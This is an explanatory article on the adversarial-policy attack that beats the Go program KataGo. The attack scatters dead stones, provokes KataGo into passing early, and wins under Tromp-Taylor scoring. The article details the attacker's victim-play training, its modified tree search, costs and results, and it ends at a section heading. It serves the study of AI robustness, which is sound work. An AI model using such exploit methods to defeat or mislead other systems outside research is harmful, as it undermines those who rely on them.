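# The early-passing exploit against the Go program KataGo and the dispute over Tromp-Taylor scoring

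## How a game of Go ends and how KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In November 2022, researchers published a program that beat KataGo in nearly every game when KataGo played without looking ahead, even though the new program played badly enough to lose to amateurs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) calls the attacking program the adversary and the copy of KataGo under attack the victim. The adversary leaves stones inside the victim's territory, the victim passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Two human players would have removed those stones and scored the game as an easy win for KataGo, but KataGo lost under the rules in force. People have disagreed ever since about whether the loss exposes a real error in KataGo or only an oddity of the rules. The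 answer depends a good deal on what a pass means and what happens to stones that nobody has captured.

### Stones, capture and territory

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of an initially empty grid, normally 19 by 19. Black goes first. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it and takes it off the board. Players may not recreate an earlier position of the whole board, so they cannot capture and recapture the same stone for ever.

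The player who holds more of the board at the end wins. A player holds a point by having a stone on it or by walling it off from the opponent, and players call the walled-off empty points territory. Black has an advantage from moving first, so White gets extra points, called komi. Komi usually includes a half point, which rules out ties, and it was 6.5 in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone. Passing early in the game wastes a turn, but near the end, when every border is closed, a player loses nothing by passing. Two passes in a row end play.

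People usually stop well before they have captured every stone they could. Suppose a lone white stone sits deep inside Black's territory, with no room to build anything that could survive. Black could surround it in a few moves. Both players can see this, so neither plays those moves, and they call the stone dead. After both players pass, they agree which stones are dead, remove them and count. If they cannot agree, they play on until the matter is clear, or a referee decides.

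A program that plays millions of games against itself needs a rule for scoring the final position without a referee or discussion between players. "Remove the dead stones" does not work as that rule, because a stone is dead if its owner could not save it with further play, and determining this can take as much skill as playing the game.

### The Tromp-Taylor rules

John Tromp and Bill Taylor, who proposed their rules in 1996, got round the difficulty by leaving dead stones out altogether. Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, set out the game in ten short sentences, and the scoring rests on one defined word, "reach". An empty point reaches a colour if a path of empty points, each next to the last horizontally or vertically, leads from it to a stone of that colour. The game ends after two consecutive passes, and then:

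- a player scores one point for each of their own stones on the board, and
- one point for each empty point that reaches only their colour.

An empty point that reaches both colours counts for neither player. Every stone still on the board at the second pass counts as alive, however hopeless its position. A player who wants to remove an enemy stone has to capture it before passing.

Taylor acknowledged that people would want something more convenient, so the page adds an optional amendment. After two passes, the players may end the game by agreeing which points to empty, and the game ends as it stands only after four passes. Taylor kept this amendment out of the ten rules, which he described as "precisely those that (e.g.) a computer or game-theoretician needs to know".

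A very small board makes it easy to see how much one dead stone can matter. *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a handout from the University of Alberta, uses a board of two rows and three columns. Black has both points of the middle column and White has one stone in the left column. If both players pass, Black scores four (two stones and the two empty points on the right) and White scores one for the lone stone. The empty point beside the white stone counts for neither player because it reaches both colours. Black wins by three, but would have won by six if the players had agreed that the white stone was dead.

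On a slightly larger board a single stone can reverse the result. Here B is a black stone, W a white stone and a dot an empty point:

```
5  .  B  W  .  B
4  .  B  W  .  .
3  .  B  W  .  .
2  .  B  W  .  .
1  .  B  W  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e
```

Without the black stone in the corner at e5, and ignoring komi, Black has five stones and five empty points, for a total of ten. White has five stones and ten empty points, for a total of fifteen, and wins by five. With the corner stone on the board, any experienced player would call it dead, since White can capture it by playing d5 and e4. But if both players pass before White does so, the nine empty points on the right form one connected region that touches both White's wall and the stone at e5, so they count for neither player. White then scores only the five stones of its wall, while Black scores eleven points and wins by six.

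White could have avoided this without losing any points. If White plays d5 and e4, with Black passing in between, the corner stone is captured and White has seven stones and eight empty points, which is fifteen again. Under this way of counting, a stone placed in one's own territory replaces an empty point worth one with a stone worth one, so cleaning up the board completely takes time but loses no points.

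### Pass-alive groups

A computer can determine that some groups of stones are safe without judging what good play would be. KataGo's official rules page defines a pass-alive group as a connected set of stones that the opponent could not capture by any sequence of consecutive moves, even if the owner passed on every turn for the rest of the game.

The following black group, on the bottom edge of a larger board, qualifies:

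```
2  B  B  B  B  B
1  .  B  .  W  B
   a  b  c  d  e
```

White would have to fill every liberty of Black's group to capture it, including a1 and c1. A white stone at a1 would have no liberty and would come off immediately. A white stone at c1 would fill the last liberty of the white stone at d1, and both would come off because Black's group would still have a1. White can never fill both holes at once, so White cannot capture the group even with unlimited free moves.

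Black's wall in column b of the earlier board does not qualify. It is alive in the ordinary sense, because if White invades column a, Black can answer and divide the space into two separate holes. But if Black only passes, White can play a1 through a5, and the fifth stone takes the wall's last liberty and captures it. White's wall in column c fails for the same reason, since Black could capture it with five unanswered moves from d1 to d5.

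David Benson published a method in 1976 that finds all such groups without playing out any moves. For Black, it starts with all of Black's chains and all the regions that black stones enclose. A region is vital to a chain if every empty point in it is a liberty of that chain. The method removes each chain that has fewer than two vital regions, then each region that has a removed chain on its border. It repeats both steps, since some chains may now have too few vital regions, until a full round changes nothing. The remaining chains are pass-alive. In the edge position, Black's chain has two vital regions (a1 by itself, and c1 with d1) and survives the first round. The wall in column b has only one vital region, column a, so it is removed.

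Pass-alive territory is a region enclosed by pass-alive groups in which every point, with at most one exception, is next to a pass-alive group. To live inside, an invader would need at least two holes that only its own stones touch, and such a region has no room for them. The points c1 and d1 meet this condition, so the white stone at d1 is in Black's pass-alive territory and cannot form a living group there.

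KataGo's designers used the concept of pass-alive areas to soften the Tromp-Taylor rules. In the version that Wang and colleagues used for all their games, the scoring program removes enemy stones from pass-alive areas before counting. It would remove the stone at d1 without Black having to capture it. The stone at e5 on the five-by-five board would stay, since White's wall is not pass-alive, and Black would still win by six. Much of what human players treat as settled territory is not provably safe in this way, so the modified rules leave dead stones there on the board.

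### The rules KataGo can play under

Go is played under several sets of rules, and KataGo can play under most of them. The largest difference between the rule sets is which of two scoring methods they use.

The Tromp-Taylor and Chinese rules both use area scoring, which counts a player's stones plus the empty points they surround. When a program plays under area scoring, two passes end the game and it is scored immediately.

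Territory scoring, the Japanese custom, counts the empty points a player surrounds plus the enemy stones captured, but not the player's own stones on the board. With sensible play, the two methods nearly always agree to within a point. They differ sharply, however, in how capturing a dead stone affects the score. In the earlier five-by-five example, if the players agree that the stone at e5 is dead, White has ten points of territory and one prisoner, for a total of eleven. If White has to prove it by playing d5 and e4 while Black passes, those two stones fill two points of White's territory, and the total falls to nine.

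In December 2017, before KataGo existed, its developer David Wu wrote on a Go forum as lightvector, in *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, that all the major attempts to train neural networks for Go had used area scoring, because a program can then capture every dead stone and resolve the whole board without changing the result. He asked whether a version of territory scoring could allow the same thing, and suggested one in which players would lose a point for each move on the board. After two passes, the game would enter a cleanup phase in which they could move without penalty, and after two more passes it would end. Robert Jasiek, a rules specialist, replied that such a scheme would lead to "pass-fights", in which the players struggle over who passes when. He also held that no program could apply real Japanese-style rules exactly, because the status of a stone under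 those rules depends on perfect play, and checking every variation is infeasible in most positions.

The rules that KataGo eventually adopted have two cleanup phases instead of one. The first changes only the rules about repeated captures, so that players can resolve any position the change unsettles. The second gives players a point for every move they make, so that they can capture dead stones without loss. According to the rules page, the phases are separate because, if both changes took effect at once, players might fight over the last pass in order to make a protective move while it earns a point.

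Territory scoring with cleanup and area scoring treat a premature pass differently, and this difference is important to the dispute over the exploit. With cleanup, a player who passes while dead enemy stones are still on the board gets another chance to capture them. Under area scoring, the player gets no other chance if the opponent also passes.

A separate option, called SelfPlayOpts on the rules page, shortens games that KataGo plays against itself. It ends the game as soon as every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or to pass-alive territory, since further play could not change the result. Wang and colleagues use the term "modified Tromp-Taylor rules" for area scoring with this option switched on and pass-alive areas cleared. KataGo also has settings for games against people, such as friendlyPassOk, which makes it pass more readily.

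### How KataGo chooses a move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo's two main parts, a neural network that evaluates a position without looking ahead and a search that examines possible future moves. The design follows AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi.

The network receives the position as a stack of grids that mark each side's stones, the chains that are short of liberties, the locations of the last five moves, and the areas that are pass-alive for each side. It also receives a short list of numbers encoding the komi, the rules in force, and which of the last five moves were passes.

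From this input the network computes several outputs, two of which matter here. The policy head gives a probability to every possible move, which on a full-sized board means 361 points and the pass. Because a pass has no location, the policy head computes its probability separately, from a summary of the whole board. The value head estimates who will win. It also estimates the final margin and who will own each point, mainly because these more detailed predictions speed up learning. A loss alone does not show which part of the board the network misjudged.

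In the experiments on KataGo, "no search" means that the program simply plays moves that the policy head rates highly. Wang and colleagues estimated that the network they mainly attacked plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search.

Before it moves, KataGo normally runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position and follows a line of moves down the tree, preferring moves that the policy head rates highly, that have turned out well so far, or that the search has hardly tried. When the line reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, evaluates it with the network, and uses the result to update the averages of all the positions leading to it. If the line reaches a finished game, for instance because both sides have passed, the search uses the actual result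 under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

Each such step is called a visit. After the allotted number of visits, KataGo chooses a move based on how often the search explored each one, with heavily explored moves much more likely to be chosen. More visits generally mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, the same network is much stronger than the best human players.

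KataGo learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. Training adjusted the policy head to imitate the outcome of the search and the value head to predict the winner. The search looks a little further ahead than the network alone, so imitating it improves the network, which in turn improves the search. Wu's first main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Wu estimated that this was about a fiftieth of the computation that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's program of the same type, had needed.

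In that run, Wu had KataGo play every game to the end, whereas AlphaZero resigned lost positions, so KataGo's network saw many endings. These endings counted for less in training, because once the losing side's estimated chance of winning had stayed below 5 percent for five turns, the program searched less on each move and discarded some of the data. When the estimated chance was 1 percent, Wu's formula kept a position for training with a probability of 28 percent. Wu also added a tiny bias towards passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score, so that games would end sooner.

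The rules also varied from game to game. The first run used the Tromp-Taylor rules with the allowance for pass-alive territory, and randomized the komi, the board size, and the rules on repetition and self-capture. Later training also switched between area and territory scoring. Because the network receives these settings as input, a single network should in principle learn to play by each rule set, including those that treat uncaptured stones as alive.

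KataGo has been trained since 2020 in a public project that runs on volunteers' computers. By September 2026, its website listed more than 106 million training games, and its strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Wang and colleagues mainly attacked a network of an older and smaller design from the same project. They call it Latest because it was the strongest network with a reliable rating when they did their experiments.

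## How the attacking program was trained

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary using KataGo's own training system. Their main change was to have the adversary play against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games, rather than against itself, so that it could specialize in exploiting that copy's mistakes.

### From simulated robots to Go

Four of the researchers had already tried this on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents to beat programs that had learned through self-play to control simulated bodies in two-player contests. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The new blocker trained for less than 3 percent as long as the runner had, and it never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, which disrupted the runner,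 and it won 86 percent of the time. A normal blocker, which stood and tried to block the runner, won 47 percent of the time.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's input with a fixed value. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker but beat the adversarial blocker 99 percent of the time. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning because seeing it made the runner play badly, and hardly at all by getting in the runner's way. Unusual behavior alone was not enough to win, since a blocker that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 percent of the time.

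The method works because freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. If the victim always chooses its moves with the same probabilities in a given position, its behaviour is part of the environment, and the adversary can learn by ordinary trial and error which moves work. In self-play, the opponent keeps changing. Some idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but training a large neural network in practice has no such guarantee, and a weakness that neither side happens to attack can remain for a long time.

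Michael Dennis, who had worked on the robots, then devised a Go position meant to make KataGo err, and Wang and colleagues credit that position with inspiring the project. In the comments under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post by the team, Adam Gleave recalled that about half of the people who offered a view on the project's prospects thought anyone was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one.

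At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind developed a similar method called approximate best response. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a particular opponent, and the opponent's exploitability is how far that score exceeds the result under perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play scores zero on average. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so that player's exploitability is a quarter of a point per round. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so nobody can compute a best response, but researchers can train a program to approximate one. The opponent's exploitability is at least as large as the amount by which the trained program's average score exceeds the result under perfect play.

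Timbers and colleagues tested their method on a private replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90 percent of games when the replica played without search and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits per move. How impressive these results are depends on the replica's strength, but the replica had never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared it with three other opponents of known strength, and their estimates ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly better than the best humans.

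It is unclear whether the two teams found the same weakness. Gleave thought they had not. The Go team had by then found a second attack, which captures a large ring of stones, and a finished game in an early version of the DeepMind paper did not look like the result of that attack. A reader replied under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the same early version described a glitch in how AlphaZero evaluated passes at the end of the game, which sounded a lot like the passing exploit against KataGo. If the reader is right, two separately trained programs share a weakness in how they handle passing. Gleave had encouraged Timbers and colleagues to publish full game records, which would help settle the question, but they had moved on to other projects.

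### What the attacker may do

Security researchers call a description of what an attacker can do a threat model. In the Go experiments, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. Lan and colleagues had shown that KataGo with fewer than 50 visits could play badly after they added two chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues found this unrealistic because the altered record made it look as if KataGo itself had just chosen a poor move, and because an attacker who could force an opponent's moves could make it resign.

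Outside the game, the attacker could give the victim's network any position and read its output, but it could not see the network's weights, the numbers set by training. Computer scientists call this gray-box access. Gleave and colleagues had allowed themselves even less access in their work with robots, where they could only watch what the victim did. KataGo's weights are public, so the restriction was self-imposed. Because the method doesn't need the weights, it should work for anyone who can run a copy of a Go program, including a commercial one.

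The threat model also assumes that the victim does not learn from its losses. Gleave and colleagues had defended this assumption by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a model after testing it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

An attacker could beat KataGo under these terms simply by training a copy of it for longer. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues measured the compute used to train and run the adversary as well as its wins. They also looked for a cycle of winners like the one in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and human amateurs beat the adversary, which would not happen if the adversary were simply better at Go than KataGo.

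### Games against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues call their procedure victim-play. The adversary plays games against a frozen victim, and the training program records only the positions where it is the adversary's turn, since the aim is to exploit the victim, not to imitate it. The adversary's network then learns from its own search and from the results of the games, as KataGo's did.

The adversary's network has 6 blocks (groups of layers) and 96 channels (the grids of numbers that each layer passes to the next). Latest has 40 blocks and 256 channels, and needs about 48 times as much arithmetic to evaluate a position. The adversary partly made up for its smaller network by searching, with 600 visits per move, while the victim played directly from its policy head, without searching.

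The adversary's weights started at random values. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the rule against reading them and might have produced just another strong Go player, whereas a network with random starting weights is more likely to find odd strategies. But such a network loses almost every game against a good opponent, and a program that always loses has little to learn from. KataGo's extra outputs helped because even a lost game provides data on who ended up owning each point.

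Wang and colleagues kept many of KataGo's other settings. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 up to 19 by 19, with 35 percent of games on the full-sized board. Training used each recorded position at most four times before waiting for new games. They switched off handicap games and the random variation of komi, which help make KataGo a versatile teaching tool but are not useful for an attack.

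### A search that predicts the victim's replies

Ordinary tree search models the opponent as choosing moves the same way the searching player does. That is reasonable in self-play, where both players are the same program. But the adversary's opponent makes a particular kind of mistake, and a search based on good replies will miss the chance to exploit it. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search to use one rule on the adversary's turns and another on the victim's. They call this Adversarial MCTS, after Monte Carlo tree search, and trained the adversary with a version called A-MCTS-S, where the S stands for "sample".

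When a line of the search reaches a position x in which the adversary is to move, the program computes a score for each position c that one legal move can lead to, and follows the move with the highest score:

```
score(c) = V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))
```

- V(c) is the average value, from the adversary's side, of the positions the search has examined from c onwards. For a move it has not yet tried, the program starts from the average at x and subtracts a penalty that grows as the search covers more of the likely alternatives.
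- π(c) is the probability that the adversary's policy head gives to the move leading to c.
- S(x) and S(c) count the positions that the search has examined from x and from c onwards, including x and c themselves where they qualify for the count.
- α is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets.

The second term is a bonus for moves to which the policy head gives a high probability but which the search has rarely visited. Suppose that α is 1 and S(x) is 101, so that the square root is 10, and that values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Move A has an average value of 0.10, a policy probability of 0.40 and a count of 79. Its bonus is 0.40 × 10 / 80, or 0.05, for a total of 0.15. Move B has a lower average value of −0.05 and a policy probability of 0.25, but its count is only 9, so its bonus is 0.25 × 10 / 10, or 0.25, for a total of 0.20. The search therefore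 visits B next. Each visit shrinks B's bonus, so if its average value doesn't improve, the search returns to A after a few more visits.

Ordinary search applies this rule in reverse at the opponent's turns, following the reply that looks worst for the searching player. A-MCTS-S instead runs the victim's network on the position and picks a reply at random, weighted by the policy head's probabilities.

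This change lets the search find the passing exploit. Suppose that after some move by the adversary, the victim's policy head gives an 80 percent probability to a pass that would lose the game. Ordinary search would soon find that passing is bad for the victim and switch to other replies, so it would rate the adversary's move poorly. A-MCTS-S continues to follow the pass on about four visits in five. When it then tries a pass for the adversary, the game ends and is scored as a win for the adversary, which raises the average value of the adversary's original move.

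A-MCTS-S also changes what goes into the averages and counts. Finished games and positions where the adversary is to move have a weight of 1. Unfinished positions where the victim is to move have a weight of 0, so they add nothing to V or S. This weighting fits the adversary's training, since its network trained only on its own turns and had no practice in judging positions where the victim is to move.

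After 600 visits, the program chooses a move at random, with probabilities proportional to S(c)<sup>1/τ</sup>. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours the moves the search explored most. In the example above, move A would be about 9 times as likely as move B at a temperature of 1, and about 77 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5.

A-MCTS-S almost perfectly predicts the moves of a victim that plays without search. The only remaining difference is that KataGo normally averages its evaluations of several rotated or reflected copies of the board, while A-MCTS-S skips this averaging to save time. Wang and colleagues also wrote a version that includes it, A-MCTS-S++, which needs up to eight times as much computation to simulate the victim.

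Predictions from the victim's policy head are much less accurate when the victim searches, because search can overrule the policy head. A-MCTS-R, where the R stands for "recursive", instead runs the victim's own search at every victim turn in the adversary's tree. If it uses the same settings as the real victim, it models that victim exactly, although the two may still choose different moves because the search involves chance. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. That is practical against a victim with 8 visits, but against one with 4,096, each step of the adversary's look-ahead would need thousands of steps of the victim's. The passing adversary trained only with A-MCTS-S, against victims that did not search.

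### Six checkpoints of increasing strength

KataGo's developers publish versions of its network saved throughout its training, called checkpoints. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary against six of them in order of increasing strength, a sequence called a curriculum. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games against one checkpoint, they moved the adversary on to the next.

| Checkpoint | Blocks | Positions in its training data (millions) |
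|---|---|---|
| 127 (cp127) | 20 | 1,228 |
| 200 | 40 | 1,413 |
| 300 | 40 | 1,809 |
| 400 | 40 | 2,373 |
| 469 | 40 | 2,715 |
| 505 (Latest) | 40 | 2,899 |

The researchers started with cp127, the strongest KataGo network with 20 blocks, because it took less computation to run than the larger networks. They included checkpoint 469 to compare results with their earlier experiments. The series of training opponents ended with Latest, although a few larger networks with 60 blocks already existed. Those may have been up to 150 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 70 percent of games, but they had played too few rated games for anyone to be sure.

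Starting the training against cp127 probably also made the first stage much easier. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues matched cp127, playing without search, against a program that played random legal moves and passed only if cp127 had just passed and a second pass would win. The random program won every game. An untrained network, which moves more or less at random, could therefore have won some early games and learned from them to provoke the victim into passing.

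### What it cost and how often it won

Training the adversary took the equivalent of 12 days on one A6000, a workstation graphics processor. Wang and colleagues convert this to 20.4 days on a V100, an older data-centre processor, to compare it with KataGo's training. Most of the computation went into playing the games, which includes running the victim.

The compute figure for Latest is an estimate, because volunteers did much of the training. They started from the best networks of an earlier run, which used 6,730 V100-days according to KataGo's records. Scaling this up by the amount of training data gives at least 15,881 V100-days for Latest, assuming that a position in the volunteers' data took at least as much computation to produce as one in the earlier run. The volunteers' larger networks and deeper searches support that assumption. But KataGo stores and reuses some evaluations, and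 if the volunteers' machines reused them much more often, the true figure could be lower.

By this estimate, the adversary needed 0.13 percent of the computation used to train Latest. Even if Latest had needed only half as much as estimated, the share would be about a quarter of one percent. The ratio of training games was similar, with about 92,000 for the adversary and 56.6 million for Latest.

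In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early account for a 2022 workshop, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported that the adversary won more than 99 percent of its games against KataGo without search. The first version of the full paper reported 999 wins in 1,000 games against Latest. In the final version, the strongest adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has sample games by this adversary after 34.1 million training steps. With 200 visits instead of 600, it still won all 160 of its games against Latest without search. David Wu has independently confirmed the weakness.

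The adversary became very specialized during training. For much of that time it won more than 90 percent of its games against both cp127 and Latest, but as it continued training against Latest, its win rate against cp127 fell to about 22 percent. Another adversary, which Wang and colleagues trained against cp127, did better against cp127 than against Latest. They conclude that different checkpoints have their own weaknesses.

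The adversary did worse against cp127 than against Latest, although Latest is the stronger player. This suggests that the adversary had not learned to play well in general, since a good player should find cp127 easier to beat. It also shows that the final strategy was narrow. An opponent that played random moves beat cp127 every time, but the adversary, with 600 visits to plan each move, lost to it in more than three games out of four.

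## What happens in a game the attacker wins

An early pass by KataGo helps the adversary only if the adversary has the higher score at that moment. The adversary usually gets ahead by enclosing one corner of the board, letting KataGo surround nearly everything else, and scattering weak stones through KataGo's area.

### From the corner to the second pass

Wang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a game in which the adversary plays Black and Latest plays White without search. By the end, Black holds the bottom-right corner, which contains no white stones. White has surrounded a much larger area that includes the top-left corner, but Black has stones scattered through it.

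Black has given up most of the board to get this position, and a beginner could see that White is ahead. On the project's web page *Pass attack*, the researchers accept that KataGo's high estimate of its own chances is right "in a way". KataGo could easily capture most of the black stones in its area and win by a wide margin, but it passes before doing so.

Many Go players who looked at the sample games thought the pass was correct. A frequent Go player, commenting on a LessWrong post about the early version of the work by Wang and colleagues, argued that the black stones were dead, so another white move would gain nothing and would lose a point under Japanese scoring. A commenter in xutw21's Reddit thread about the same work found only one black stone in the first sample game with any chance of living, and thought it probably wouldn't. This commenter said they might also have passed and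 told the opponent that the stones were dead.

Without search, the decision to pass comes directly from the policy head. David Wu tried some of the published positions and found that they tend to raise the policy head's probability of passing, according to a LessWrong commenter who quoted him from an online computer Go forum.

After KataGo passes, the adversary can choose whether to end the game. If it is ahead on the Tromp-Taylor count, it passes and wins. If it is behind, it can place another stone and wait for KataGo to pass again, which works as long as KataGo does not use the extra turns to capture the weak stones.

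### Scoring the final position

This constructed example uses round numbers but follows the same pattern as the published game. The adversary is Black and KataGo is White. After 94 moves without captures, each side has 47 stones on the board, and both players pass. Black's corner contains 90 empty points and no white stones. Of Black's 47 stones, 22 form the wall around the corner and 25 lie dead in White's area.

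Of the board's 361 points, 94 hold stones and 90 are empty points in the corner. The other 177 are empty points in White's area. If each of these connects, through other empty points, to at least one of the dead black stones, they all reach both colours and count for neither player under the Tromp-Taylor rules. Human players using area scoring would first remove the 25 dead stones, leaving 202 empty points in White's area.

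| | Black, Tromp-Taylor | White, Tromp-Taylor | Black, human scoring | White, human scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stones | 47 | 47 | 22 | 47 |
| Empty points | 90 | 0 | 90 | 202 |
| Komi | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Total | 137 | 53.5 | 112 | 255.5 |

Black wins by 83.5 points under the Tromp-Taylor rules, but White wins by 143.5 points under human scoring. The margin is the same under Japanese scoring, where White would have 233.5 points (202 of territory, 25 for prisoners and 6.5 for komi) against 90 for Black.

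White could also have reached 255.5 points under the Tromp-Taylor rules by capturing all 25 stones before passing, if Black had not managed to save any of them. White could have won without capturing them all by sealing off 84 of the 177 empty points so that they touched only white stones. It would then have had 137.5 points and won by half a point.

White still loses under the modified rules used in the experiments, which remove enemy stones from pass-alive areas before counting. In the Reddit thread, Adam Gleave explained that White's territory in the first sample game was not pass-alive. If White passed on every turn, Black could eventually capture the white stones enclosing that territory.

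Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who later became an author of the paper, replied that White could also capture everything in Black's corner if Black only passed. If neither side had any pass-alive territory, Pelrine asked, shouldn't White win by komi? Gleave answered that the pass-alive test only decides whether the scoring program removes enemy stones, and that a player can score empty points without pass-alive territory. Black's corner counted because it had no white stones in it. A single white stone there, however hopeless, would have given White the game.

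Suppose that, in the constructed example, one of White's 47 stones were in Black's corner. The 90 empty points would then reach both colours and count for neither, so Black would have only the 47 points from its stones. White would have 47 plus komi and would win by 6.5. The adversary therefore has to keep its corner free of KataGo's stones while leaving some of its own in KataGo's area. If KataGo played a stone in the corner, the adversary would have to capture it before the game ended.

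### What KataGo expected

To find out why the victim passes, Wang and colleagues played 250 games between the adversary and Latest without search. Latest passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass.

In all 250 games, Latest's value head estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent after its last move, which in a typical loss was the pass. It won 1.2 percent of the games. Gleave reported on Reddit that the estimate was usually above 99.9 percent when Latest passed.

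The network's score predictions were also far off. After its last move, Latest predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points across games. It was one move away from losing by an average of 86.26 points. These averages are close to the two margins in the constructed example, where White wins by 143.5 points under human scoring and loses by 83.5 under the Tromp-Taylor rules. KataGo's forecast therefore looks much like the score it would have got with the dead stones removed.

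The average losing margin also gives a rough estimate of the size of the adversary's corner. If both sides have the same number of stones and the victim scores no empty points, the margin is the number of empty points in the corner, minus komi if the adversary is Black and plus komi if it is White. Komi cancels out over equal numbers of games with each colour, so an average margin of 86 points would mean about 86 empty points, just under a quarter of the board.

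The adversary kept increasing this margin during training, even after it was winning nearly every game against Latest. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that it was still learning, although a one-point win in Go counts the same as a hundred-point win. Based on the same arithmetic, it was probably learning to keep a larger corner.

Wang and colleagues also compared how well the two networks predicted the final score at the adversary's second-to-last move. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between prediction and result, was 49,742 for the victim and 3.18 for the adversary. The square roots give typical errors of about 223 and 1.8 points.

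An error of 223 points is very large on a board with 361 points, but it varied little from game to game. On average, the victim predicted a win by 134.5 points and lost by 86.26, a difference of about 221 points. Almost all of its error therefore came from the same repeated mistake, and only a small part came from ordinary variation in its predictions.

The adversary estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6 percent, and its actual win rate was 98.8 percent. This shows that even a small neural network can learn to judge these positions, although the adversary had an advantage over Latest because it had spent most of its training on games of this kind. Wang and colleagues conjecture that Latest misjudged the positions because they were very different from anything it had encountered in self-play.

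Passing and losing occurred together in the 250 games, but this does not prove that the pass caused the loss, because a player that misjudges a position this badly might have lost anyway. Wang and colleagues ruled this out with the pass-alive defence, a hard-coded rule that stops KataGo from passing early. With it, Latest won all 1,600 evaluation games against the same adversary.

### Simpler versions of the trick

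The attacker may only need to scatter dead stones and wait for KataGo to pass, which would hardly require a neural network. Pelrine suspected this in the Reddit thread, writing that a human seemed able to copy the attack easily. Alternatively, the adversary may arrange its stones in a pattern that happens to confuse the network, much as small changes to an image can make a program misclassify it. In the same thread, David Wu asked how far the attack relied on a flaw of that sort, which is very hard to fix, and how far KataGo had had too little training on such positions.

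Wang and colleagues tested four simple programs, which they based on the adversary's behaviour:

- **Edge** plays random legal moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room, and so works its way inwards.
- **Spiral** also starts at the edge, but fills the board in a fixed anticlockwise order.
- **Random** chooses any legal move with equal probability.
- **Mirror** reflects the opponent's last move across a diagonal of the board, or plays the nearest legal point if that one is taken.

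None of these programs learns or plans ahead. Each has an added rule to pass if the victim has just passed and a second pass would win. The researchers scored these games with a separate script so that they could also use the programs against other Go software. Gleave said they had checked the script's results against KataGo's own scoring.

Edge, which plays at random along the sides of the board, did best against Latest, winning 45 percent of games in which it played White and Latest played without search. That is a high win rate against an opponent of near-professional strength, but it is far below the adversary's nearly perfect record. On average, all four programs finished well behind Latest on points.

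The simple programs nearly always needed komi to win, and they almost never won as Black. If both players have 60 stones on the board, and dead stones leave every empty area touching both colours, neither side scores any empty points. Black then has 60 points and White has 66.5 with komi, so White wins. A program that scatters stones everywhere can win this way as White. As Black it would lose by the same 6.5 points, and it would need at least seven more points to win.

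The adversary gets those points from its corner. It wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points, because it spoils KataGo's territory while keeping an area of its own that KataGo never enters. None of the four programs tries to do this.

Without search, the older checkpoint cp127 lost every game to both Edge and Random. Latest, which had more training and a larger network, lost to them far less often. Ordinary self-play or the larger network evidently reduced the weakness without removing it, but the comparison cannot separate their effects because both changed.

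These results suggest that the basic trick is simple and that the adversary learned a more complicated version of it. The fully trained adversary usually lost to cp127, even though a fixed strategy of making one clean corner and placing some dead stones elsewhere ought to beat cp127 easily. So some of what the adversary had learned must have been specific to Latest, such as where to put the stones or when KataGo was likely to pass. The experiments do not show which of these details mattered, because none of the simple programs made a clean corner and varied only the placement of the weak stones.

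### Smaller boards

The adversary also beat Latest without search on every board size from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, each time by getting it to pass early. For the evaluation, Wang and colleagues set komi at 8.5 on the 7-by-7 board, 9.5 on the 8-by-8 board and 6.5 on the others, following David Wu's analysis of which values were fair. A configuration mistake had swapped the values for the 8-by-8 and 9-by-9 boards during training, but the adversary still won on both sizes.

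On boards of 12 by 12 and smaller, the attacker sometimes played around the edge instead of mainly in one corner, much like the Edge program. Playing in a corner is therefore only one way to get ahead on the count before KataGo passes. The researchers' later cyclic attack, which captures a large ring of stones, won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 because the attacker needs room to set up the ring.

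### An amateur against the adversary

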